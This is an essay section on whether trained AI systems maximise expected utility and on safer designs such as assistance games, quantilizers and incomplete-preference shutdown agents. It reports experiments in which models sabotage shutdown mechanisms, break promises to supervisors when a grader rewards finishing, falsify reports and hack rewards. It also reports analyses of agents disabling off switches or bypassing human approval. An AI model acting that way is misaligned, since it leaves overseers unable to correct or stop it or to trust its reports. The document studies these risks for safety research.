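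Thorstad's comparison with a bank robbery is most reassuring if an agent's other values can outweigh a very large gain from seizing control. Suppose a machine gains 1 unit of utility for each product it makes and loses a million units if it disempowers humanity. If seizing control would let it make only a thousand more products, it has no reason to do so. If its abilities grow until seizing control would let it make ten million more, doing so yields more utility under the same utility function. Capping the utility it can gain from products below a million would prevent this. Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that future machines will lack such a limit. But good behaviour from a weaker machine would not show whether it had one.

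## Do systems trained by reinforcement learning really maximise anything?

The delivery robot disables its off switch because doing so raises its expected utility, and Marklund and colleagues also assume an agent that finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Training on a reward may not produce such an agent. It makes a network more likely to act in ways that have scored well. Researchers have to find out by experiment what, if anything, the network then maximises.

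### When the description is empty

Any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. For example, a robot that drives in circles until its battery runs out maximises a function that assigns 1 to the exact sequence of movements it made and 0 to every other sequence. A utility function chosen this way only restates the behaviour, so it cannot be used to predict what the robot would do in a different building.

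Even when a more sensible utility function fits, others usually fit too. Suppose a robot takes the steady 40-minute route, which has a utility of 80. It may assign the fast route a 30% chance of taking 90 minutes and give that outcome a utility of 0, which makes the fast route worth 0.7 × 100 = 70. Or it may assign a 10% chance and a utility of −200, which gives 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70. Levine notes that many combinations of world model and goal fit the same behaviour, and that without further assumptions nobody can recover both from behaviour alone.

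If a reliable traffic report puts the chance of a long delay at 10%, the first robot switches to the fast route and the second does not. Calling a system a maximiser is therefore informative if one goal, combined with the system's beliefs, predicts its choices in situations that were not used to infer the goal. Levine's example of a thermostat fails this test. If someone wires its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it makes a cold room colder, because each fall in temperature triggers more cooling.

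### Reward and what a system learns from it

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alexander Turner, who had proved the theorems about power-seeking, argued against the common inference that a system trained on reward will come to want reward. In a policy-gradient method, the reward is a number that scales the change to the network's weights. The network need not receive it as an input, and developers can run the trained system without calculating any reward.

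*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats Turner's example of a robot that learns to pick up rubbish. Training might produce a computation that makes the robot grab whatever its rubbish detector finds near the centre of its view. The robot would then earn reward without representing reward.

Turner also pointed out that an agent learns only from what it tries. The robot might be able to get the maximum reward by tampering with the computer that records rewards, but if it never tries this in training, no update makes tampering more likely. AIXI, by contrast, considers every possible plan, including those it has never tried.

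*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) measures how much this limit matters. In its games, a key usually works, but sometimes the evidence favours switching to a hammer. Before RL, language models hedged between the two. When training included enough successful switches, the models switched more often when switching was the better choice and less often when it was not. On new problems, this training closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original model and the optimal policy. The models' beliefs, however, moved away from the Bayesian ideal in the direction of the reward. When the hammer was rarely needed, training made matters worse and cut the small probability that the original model gave the hammer by a quarter to a half. The trained models therefore chose nearly as an expected-utility maximiser would, but only where both actions had succeeded during training.

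### The coin at the end of the level

Also in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues published experiments on what agents learn when two goals earn the same reward. One agent played CoinRun, a platform game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still skilfully avoided the obstacles and went to the end, often ignoring the coin. Another agent, trained in mazes with cheese in the upper right corner, still went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.

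This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something its designers did not intend. Unlike the points in the boat race, the reward for the coin was correct. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same return in every training level, so more training on those levels could not have distinguished the two goals. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates how chance can decide such cases. Training reinforces a strategy that a model happens to explore early, so the model uses it more and training reinforces it again.

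The coin experiment is good evidence that a correct reward can teach the wrong behaviour, but weaker evidence that the agent had a goal of its own. A habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles would explain the result just as well as a goal of reaching the end. To tell the two apart, the researchers would need a level where the only route to the end starts by going left.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

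Language models can use another strategy, because their training data describes reinforcement learning and they can form beliefs about how their work is scored. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and a version of OpenAI's o3 returned 4.

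Models can act on such beliefs without writing them down, and may recognise an obvious conflict between user and grader as a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the beliefs by further training:

1. They generated thousands of articles, memos and textbook passages describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
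2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

The simplest tasks involved matters of style, such as whether to build a list in Python with a loop or with a one-line "comprehension". The measure is

gap = R(grader wants *f*, other party does not) − R(other party wants *f*, grader does not)

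where R is how often a copy's code has feature *f*. If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

The method needs documents that put two parties' preferences in conflict. In early trials the researchers taught models only one party's preference, and the models' behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party it was. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership would endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions. When the documents described conflicting preferences, the method could identify which party a model had learned to please. The researchers checked this with models they had trained to please users, the grader or the leadership.

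They then tested several stages of an o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little.

In a more serious test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but cannot complete its task without it. One set of documents taught that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set taught the reverse. The model broke its promise in the following share of attempts:

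| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early stage and by about 68 at the late stage. The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading ones that favoured finishing, so the documents had not taught it to be dishonest. It kept its promise mainly when it believed honesty was rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports the same pattern in a task where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

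Learning to cheat also seems to strengthen the tendency. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 33 points in the grader's favour, while a version that Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, had trained to hack rewards had a gap of 86 points. The gap changed far less in a similar reward-hacking version of the model Kimi K2.5.

These findings are compatible with Turner's argument, because he denied only that reward must become the goal, but they weaken any reassurance developers might take from it. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from unreleased versions of one model, o3, mostly on coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before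 and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it does not refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always have this effect.

The tests also don't establish a model's motive. It might seek a high score for its own sake, or to stop developers from modifying some other goal. Both motives produce similar behaviour while a grader is present, but a model with the second motive has no reason to please a grader that can no longer affect it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least roughly as plausible and carry different risks.

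### Would more varied training help?

The obvious remedy for the coin agent is to put the coin in different places. For language models, varied training may also favour general habits over narrow ones. If developers spread 10,000 training attempts over 1,000 kinds of task, a habit that works on only one kind has about ten chances to be reinforced. A habit of working out what the grader will reward can be reinforced in all 10,000, and so can a habit of doing what the developers intend.

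Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) turns reasoning of this kind into a mathematical framework that describes which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate if training is varied enough. In that model, each tenfold fall in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

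The o3 results do not test this prediction, because they compare stages of one training run, not runs with different amounts of variety. If the prediction is right, more variety would remove narrow mistakes like the coin agent's, but would not determine whether a model does what its developers intend or what its grader rewards. These two behaviours differ in training only when the grader is wrong, and in those cases a model that seeks reward scores higher than one that does what its developers intend.

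### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) approached the matter from the other side in *Utility Engineering*. They did not ask what training had rewarded. They asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes described in words, and checked whether a single utility function could account for the answers. In their statistical model, each outcome's utility is a normal distribution with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability of choosing A over B is

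Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 76% of the time.

This formula fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The larger models also had fewer of the cyclic preferences that a money pump exploits, and their utility for a lottery was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. The lottery result is the most relevant to MEU, because a consistent ranking of guaranteed outcomes doesn't show how a model treats risk.

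Critics doubt that the answers reveal preferences. Some models tend to pick whichever option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent. They argued that models choose by position when they are indifferent but have to pick, but the pattern could equally be a habit unrelated to the outcomes. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) re-examined the widely reported finding that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. They found that the result depended heavily on forcing a choice, and that the model mostly rated the lives as equal when given that option.

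*Stated values revealed habits* objects more broadly that if models adjust their answers to please whoever is evaluating them, their reports about themselves are poor evidence of what they would do. It adds that simple dilemmas are too unlike real work to predict behaviour there. The consistency could also come from imitation. People agree that it is better to receive $1,000 than $10 and to save two lives than one, so a model that imitates human writing more accurately will give more consistent answers whether or not it pursues anything. Mazeika and colleagues did let models answer more freely, and the largest chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. That is well above chance but far from reliable maximisation, and the models were still only stating choices rather than acting on them.

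### What competence requires

An agent needs beliefs as well as goals, and here there are theorems. Levine explains one by Richens and Everitt through an agent that chooses between two treatments. Suppose treatment A works only on patients with a hidden condition and treatment B only on those without it. Experimenters set the probability α that a patient has the condition, and tell the agent. If A cures a fraction *a* of the patients it can help and B a fraction *b*, an agent that wants to cure as many as possible should switch from B to A when

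α*a* = (1 − α)*b*

An agent that switches at α = 0.4 is therefore acting as though *b* were two-thirds of *a*. Richens and Everitt used this method across many variables to prove that if an agent does nearly as well as possible under a large enough family of changes to its environment, its choices determine an approximate causal model of whatever affects its utility. The thermostat fails after rewiring because it has no such model.

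Richens, Everitt and Abel then proved a companion result for agents that pursue multi-step goals. If an agent copes with a sufficiently varied set of these goals, an algorithm can extract the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's policy alone. When the goals chain *n* sub-goals together, the error falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, so quadrupling the number of sub-goals halves the error. This holds even for an agent that usually fails.

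Neither theorem identifies the agent's goals. The first assumes that the experimenters know the agent's utility function, and in the second they test the agent on goals they choose. An agent that thought the two treatments equally effective would also switch at 0.4 if it valued a cure by B only two-thirds as much, perhaps because of side effects. In Levine's example, the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb. The theorems also do not show how, or even whether, a system represents the model internally. They do support one claim of the maximiser picture, that wide competence requires accurate information about the consequences of actions.

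### Which predictions hold so far?

Describing trained systems as maximisers captures their abilities better than their goals. Within the range of their training, they often choose nearly as well as an optimal agent would. But the coin agent did not pursue its reward, and the hammer experiment shows that training can push a model further from the best action when success with that action is rare.

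The best evidence for maximiser-like behaviour is the late version of o3. Describing the model as pursuing the grader's approval is informative because it predicts how the model's choices change when its beliefs change, and does so much better at the late stage than at the early one. If that trend continues in other models, arguments about maximisers will apply to them more closely. But a system that sought approval one task at a time would have less reason to resist shutdown or gather resources than one with a goal for the distant future. None of these experiments has found a trained system that pursues one fixed objective across everything it does, which is the kind of agent the strongest arguments for catastrophe depend on.

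## Can a maximiser be made safer by changing its objective or limiting its search?

Developers can design against a maximiser of a fixed objective before one exists. They could leave a machine uncertain about what it should maximise, or make it search less hard for high scores. They could also give it preferences that no single utility function can represent, or stop judging it by outcomes. Some of these designs keep MEU and change only the utility, while others abandon MEU.

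### A machine that does not know its objective

Russell proposes an alternative to the standard model in which the machine's only aim is to satisfy people's preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are. It learns about them from human behaviour, which Russell takes to include choices, commands, permissions and inaction. He and his colleagues formalise this as an assistance game, in which a human and a machine share a reward function that only the human knows. The machine updates its beliefs about that function as the two interact.

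Uncertainty of this kind changes nothing for a machine that can never learn more about its reward. Such a machine can replace all the possible reward functions with their average and behave in the same way. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, therefore treat a human's use of the off switch as evidence about the reward. In their game, a robot has an action in mind and three choices:

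- take the action at once, bypassing the switch
- tell the human and wait, so that the human can allow the action or switch the robot off
- switch itself off, which is worth 0

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.8 to the action being worth +10 to the human and probability 0.2 to it being worth −20, and the human knows the true value.

- Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.
- Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

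Waiting is worth 4 more because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. The human's decision works like the inspection of the factory machine, which was worth paying for because it could change what the owner did next. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational, and strictly better if the robot gives some probability to both good and bad results. This robot still follows MEU, but because its utility is the human's, MEU now gives it a reason to leave the switch alone.

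The reason weakens as the robot becomes more confident. The last column below supposes that the human makes the wrong decision equally often whether the action is good or bad:

| Probability of harm | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Human error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

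A robot that is certain of an action's value gains nothing by waiting, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to bypass the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which the human allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). Serious mistakes are rarer than trivial ones in this model, and a larger β means a less reliable human. With β at 10, the human blocks the good action 27% of the time and allows the bad one 12% of the time, and waiting is still worth 5.4. With β at 20, waiting is worth 3.9, less than acting immediately, so the robot should act. That can be the right result, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

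Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence justified produced less value, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

### When an uncertain machine would still not defer

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

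| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Even a perfectly rational human does better here with an assistant that sometimes acts without asking. If the assistant always waits for approval, the human should allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code, the average is 1.75.

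If the assistant could tell the human which code it had, it could safely leave the decision to them, and the average payoff would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues proved that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, sometimes makes the best assistant defer less often. Bypassing the human does no harm in their example because the assistant knows the payoffs. If the payoff listed as −1 were really −100, an assistant that relied on the table would still run the code.

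*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two more reasons why a machine might not defer. It might not value learning, and it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. The second seems more serious in practice. If a robot's hypotheses about what people want cover only speed and cost, nothing people do can teach it that they also care about safety, and it will interpret a press of the off switch as a mistake.

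If a robot could find out for itself whether the action was worth +10 or −20, it could disable the switch, investigate and then decide. This would be worth 8, as much as waiting for a perfect human and more than waiting for a fallible one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A defender can reply that a robot which correctly learns what people want does them no harm by acting on it. But people then depend on the robot's starting hypotheses including the truth, much as they depended on the fixed objective being right. This requirement is weaker, because the hypotheses can also include false alternatives.

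A robot may still pursue the wrong goal even when the true one is among those it considers. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a human and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, shape A needs a block at the side, while shape B can take a block either at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the human picks at random among the best moves for their goal, so a block at the side is twice as likely under A. Seeing one raises the robot's probability for A from *b* to 2*b*/(1 + *b*). If it starts at 30%, it reaches only 46%, and the robot goes on to complete B. A block on top would make B more probable still, so a human who wants A has no move that would stop the robot from completing B.

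The robot can avoid this problem by assuming that people choose their moves partly to communicate. For a certain class of games, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this assumption lets the robot identify the goal in one step. They tested the approach only on the block-building task. Critics worry that such a robot will misread people who are not trying to signal anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it still responds more to what people do than a robot that takes their moves at face value.

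### Larger assistance games

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, set in a version of the video game Minecraft. A human knows which house to build, and the assistant has to work it out by watching. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses earned negative rewards.

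AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero with a network that also predicts the goal and the human's next actions, and it plans with a tree search that uses these predictions. With a simulated human, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert. It also learned from corrections, removing similar blocks after a participant had removed one or two misplaced ones.

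*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory to language models. Its system, REVOIR, lists possible meanings of a user's request and gives each a weight. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks a question only if the expected improvement is worth the trouble to the user. On household planning tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, REVOIR often acted first. Ordinary reasoning models, by contrast, asked fewer questions the more they reasoned.

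These results counter the complaint that assistance games are too hard to compute for anything but toy problems. They provide less evidence about safety, because neither team tested whether an assistant would accept being switched off, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used language models to play the users. The goals in Laidlaw and colleagues' study were houses, so they could train their assistant on real examples of what people might want. They also found that rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, as a shortcut, could easily undo the benefit, because the assistant might gain by preventing the human from acting.

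Russell lists harder problems that remain open. A machine that affects many people has to weigh their preferences against one another. People's preferences also change with experience, so a machine might gradually mould them to be easier to satisfy.

### Choosing from the top fraction

If designers cannot perfect an objective, they can limit how hard a machine pursues it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a maximiser with the task of winning money on the stock market, which has no regard for whether it causes a crash. The institute's Jessica Taylor proposed a "quantilizer" instead. It works in three steps:

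1. Start from a base distribution over actions, such as how often people would take each one.
2. Rank the actions by the utility function.
3. Choose at random from the top fraction *q* of the distribution, keeping the actions' relative frequencies.

If people take an action with probability P(*a*), the quantilizer takes it with probability at most P(*a*)/*q*. Let *c*(*a*) be the harm an action does, which is never negative and which the designers need not know how to measure. Then

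expected harm ≤ Σ (P(*a*)/*q*) × *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × (expected harm of the base distribution)

Suppose one in 10,000 of the trading plans that people would come up with causes a crash. If the crash plan makes the most money, a maximiser would choose it every time, while a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of plans would cause a crash at most 1% of the time. The essay *when to use quantilization* explains another of Taylor's results, that quantilizing achieves the highest expected utility of all the methods that multiply no action's probability by more than 1/*q*.

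A quantilizer gives up MEU as a rule for choosing actions, because it can pass over the action it ranks highest. But a designer who knows nothing about the harm except how rarely people cause it could reasonably choose a quantilizer, since it offers the best guaranteed result.

Quantilizing also limits originality. A human would have had a one-in-10,000 chance of playing AlphaGo's move 37, so a quantilizer that picked from the top 10% of human moves (*q* = 0.1) would play it at most once in 1,000 times. Making *q* small enough to allow such moves freely also loosens the harm bound, which then allows disasters that humans would rarely cause just as freely.

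The bound also weakens with repetition. If a quantilizer makes ten decisions and picks from the top 10% each time, the probability of a particular sequence can rise by a factor of 10¹⁰. Designers can avoid this by having it choose a whole plan at once, but they then need a base distribution over whole plans. For a task such as curing a disease, that distribution might contain hardly any plans that work.

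### How much pressure is best?

Developers more often use the KL penalty from language model training to keep a model close to its starting policy. This penalty limits the average change, so it protects less against rare actions than a quantilizer does. A policy with a KL divergence of about 1.1 from the starting policy can take a one-in-a-million action 10% of the time, which is 100,000 times as often as before. A quantilizer with the same divergence multiplies no action's probability by more than about 3. This difference matters if a bug in the proxy gives a rare action an enormous score.

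Marklund and colleagues proved that limited optimisation pressure can nevertheless be better than either no pressure or full pressure, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Their agent chooses a probability for each policy to maximise λ times the expected proxy reward, minus a KL penalty for leaving a starting distribution, where λ is the optimisation pressure. The starting distribution is uniform over the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's preferences. The theorem assumes that some of these policies would turn out better than others. Then, however few bits of information about the true reward the designer can provide, some proxy within that limit and some value of λ let the agent do better than it would without optimising. At full pressure, the same small amount of information leads to catastrophe under the conditions of their earlier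 bound.

A small example shows how the same proxy can help and then harm. Suppose half the starting policies are useless, with proxy and true rewards of 0. Another 49.9% are useful, with both rewards at 1. The remaining 0.1% exploit a flaw, with a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of −10.

| Pressure λ | Chance of exploiting the flaw | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.69 |
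| 2 | 1.3% | 0.74 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 23% | −1.5 |
| 10 | 98% | −9.8 |

At first, pressure mostly shifts the agent from useless policies to useful ones, because policies that exploit the flaw are so rare, but later it shifts the agent from useful policies to those that exploit the flaw. Even at the best level in the table, the expected reward is 0.74, whereas an agent that always chose a useful policy would get 1. Marklund and colleagues recognise this loss and call for methods that reduce risk without sacrificing capability.

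In early stopping, developers end training before the agent has learned to exploit its environment fully. This leaves the objective unchanged but makes the agent worse at maximising it.

Goldilocks' Law establishes that a good level of optimisation pressure exists, but a designer who sees only the proxy cannot tell what that level is. Maier and colleagues conclude from this that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation, because losing control of a system could be irreversible. Their argument supports caution more clearly than it supports any particular limit. If nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation is dangerous, the limit has to be low enough to allow for that uncertainty, and developers will give up some useful performance without knowing whether they needed to.

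### Preferences that leave the switch alone

Language models have resisted shutdown in tests. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish their work. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over a user's instructions. The experiment does not show why they resisted, though a habit of finishing tasks might explain it.

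In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley explains why it is hard to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise works competently. His theorems suggest that an agent that prefers the button unpressed will often try to prevent the pressing, even if it has to sacrifice something to do so, and that one that prefers it pressed will try to cause the pressing. An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will usually have one of these preferences.

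Thornley's solution is to give up completeness. His agent has preferences between two courses of events only if they last equally long before shutdown. Suppose a delivery robot can spend some time disabling its off switch:

| | Parcels delivered if shut down early | Parcels delivered in a full day |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 2 | 10 |
| Disable the switch | 1 | 9 |

If disabling the switch cuts the chance of an early shutdown from 50% to 1%, it raises the expected number of parcels from 6 to 8.9, so an ordinary maximiser will disable it. Thornley's robot ignores how likely each length is and compares actions only within each column, where it still maximises expected utility. Leaving the switch alone is better in both columns, so the robot will not spend time disabling it.

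The comparison requires an early shutdown to remain possible even after the robot has disabled the switch. The usual reply is that a competent agent would never be completely certain that it had prevented an early shutdown. Another drawback of the design is that the robot would be just as unwilling to spend time preventing a thief from pressing the button. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents in grid worlds to finish their tasks well at each episode length while choosing randomly between lengths. This is encouraging but far from a test on a powerful planner. An agent of this design must also keep the gaps in its preferences as it learns, although it can avoid sure losses without filling them.

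Benavoli and colleagues have a different reason for allowing incomplete preferences, which concerns people rather than the machine. Developers usually make people choose between two answers even when they cannot compare them. These people may choose differently on different days, so a machine that assumes complete preferences will infer that they are unreliable. In the off-switch game, this gives the machine less reason to defer to them. Letting people answer "I can't compare these" would avoid this error.

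For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues drop the continuity axiom instead. They show that if a robot's utility adds a fixed amount for obeying shutdown to the value of its task, the robot cannot be both useful and safe to switch off. The value of shutting down has to depend on whether the human has asked for it, and once they have, no amount of success at the task should make up for evading the instruction. A finite penalty would not guarantee this, because a valuable enough task could outweigh it. The robot therefore has a lexicographic utility, which ranks options by obedience first and uses the task only to break ties. It still averages over possible results, but does so separately for obedience and for the task.

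As with an absolute priority for safety, the robot could neglect its work for the sake of tiny reductions in the risk of disobedience. This is less of a problem if the priority applies only once someone tells the robot to stop, because it can concentrate on its task until then. But a robot that plans ahead could also avoid disobedience by preventing anyone from giving the instruction, so the priority would have to cover that kind of interference too.

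### Judging actions instead of outcomes

Marklund and colleagues warn about consequentialist objectives. A designer can instead reward the actions themselves. In their electricity grid example, engineers could score each of the coding agent's proposed changes before it took effect, without waiting to count outages, and give a low score to loosening the safety limits. An agent that maximises the expected score of its next action still follows MEU, but its utility gives it no reason to secure future results.

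However, the engineers' scores are only as good as their understanding of each change. They might reject an excellent change because it looks strange, or approve a harmful one because the agent described it well. One language model made the second mistake when monitoring coding agents for cheating. Designers can add reviewers or ask for clearer explanations, but both slow the system down. And if training rewards the agent for its total score over many changes, the agent again has a reason to influence the people who will judge later changes.

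Imitation goes further and abandons MEU, because an imitator copies people's choices whatever the consequences. It has no reason to search for loopholes that people would never use, but it also loses much of the appeal of optimisation. As Marklund and colleagues point out, a designer can reward a machine for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but cannot supply examples of people doing so. An accurate imitator could still work much faster than the people it imitated, and many instances of it could run at once.

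In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would not act in the world. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to give probabilistic answers to questions. Both would account for uncertainty, so that the system did not settle on one theory when several fitted the evidence. The system would have no preferences about what happened, so MEU would not apply to it, although people using its answers could still follow the principle. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using it as a guardrail that would estimate the probability of serious harm from an AI agent's proposed action and allow the action only if that probability was below a threshold.

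Even a pure predictor can influence events. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause customers to withdraw their money, and a system rewarded when its forecasts come true could learn to favour self-fulfilling ones. Developers can reduce this risk by training the system on records of events that its answers could not have affected. They have less control over how people use it. Someone could ask which plan is most likely to raise a company's profits, carry out that plan and ask again, which would make the predictor part of an agent with a crude objective. The system could also predict the plan's side effects, but only if the user asked about them.
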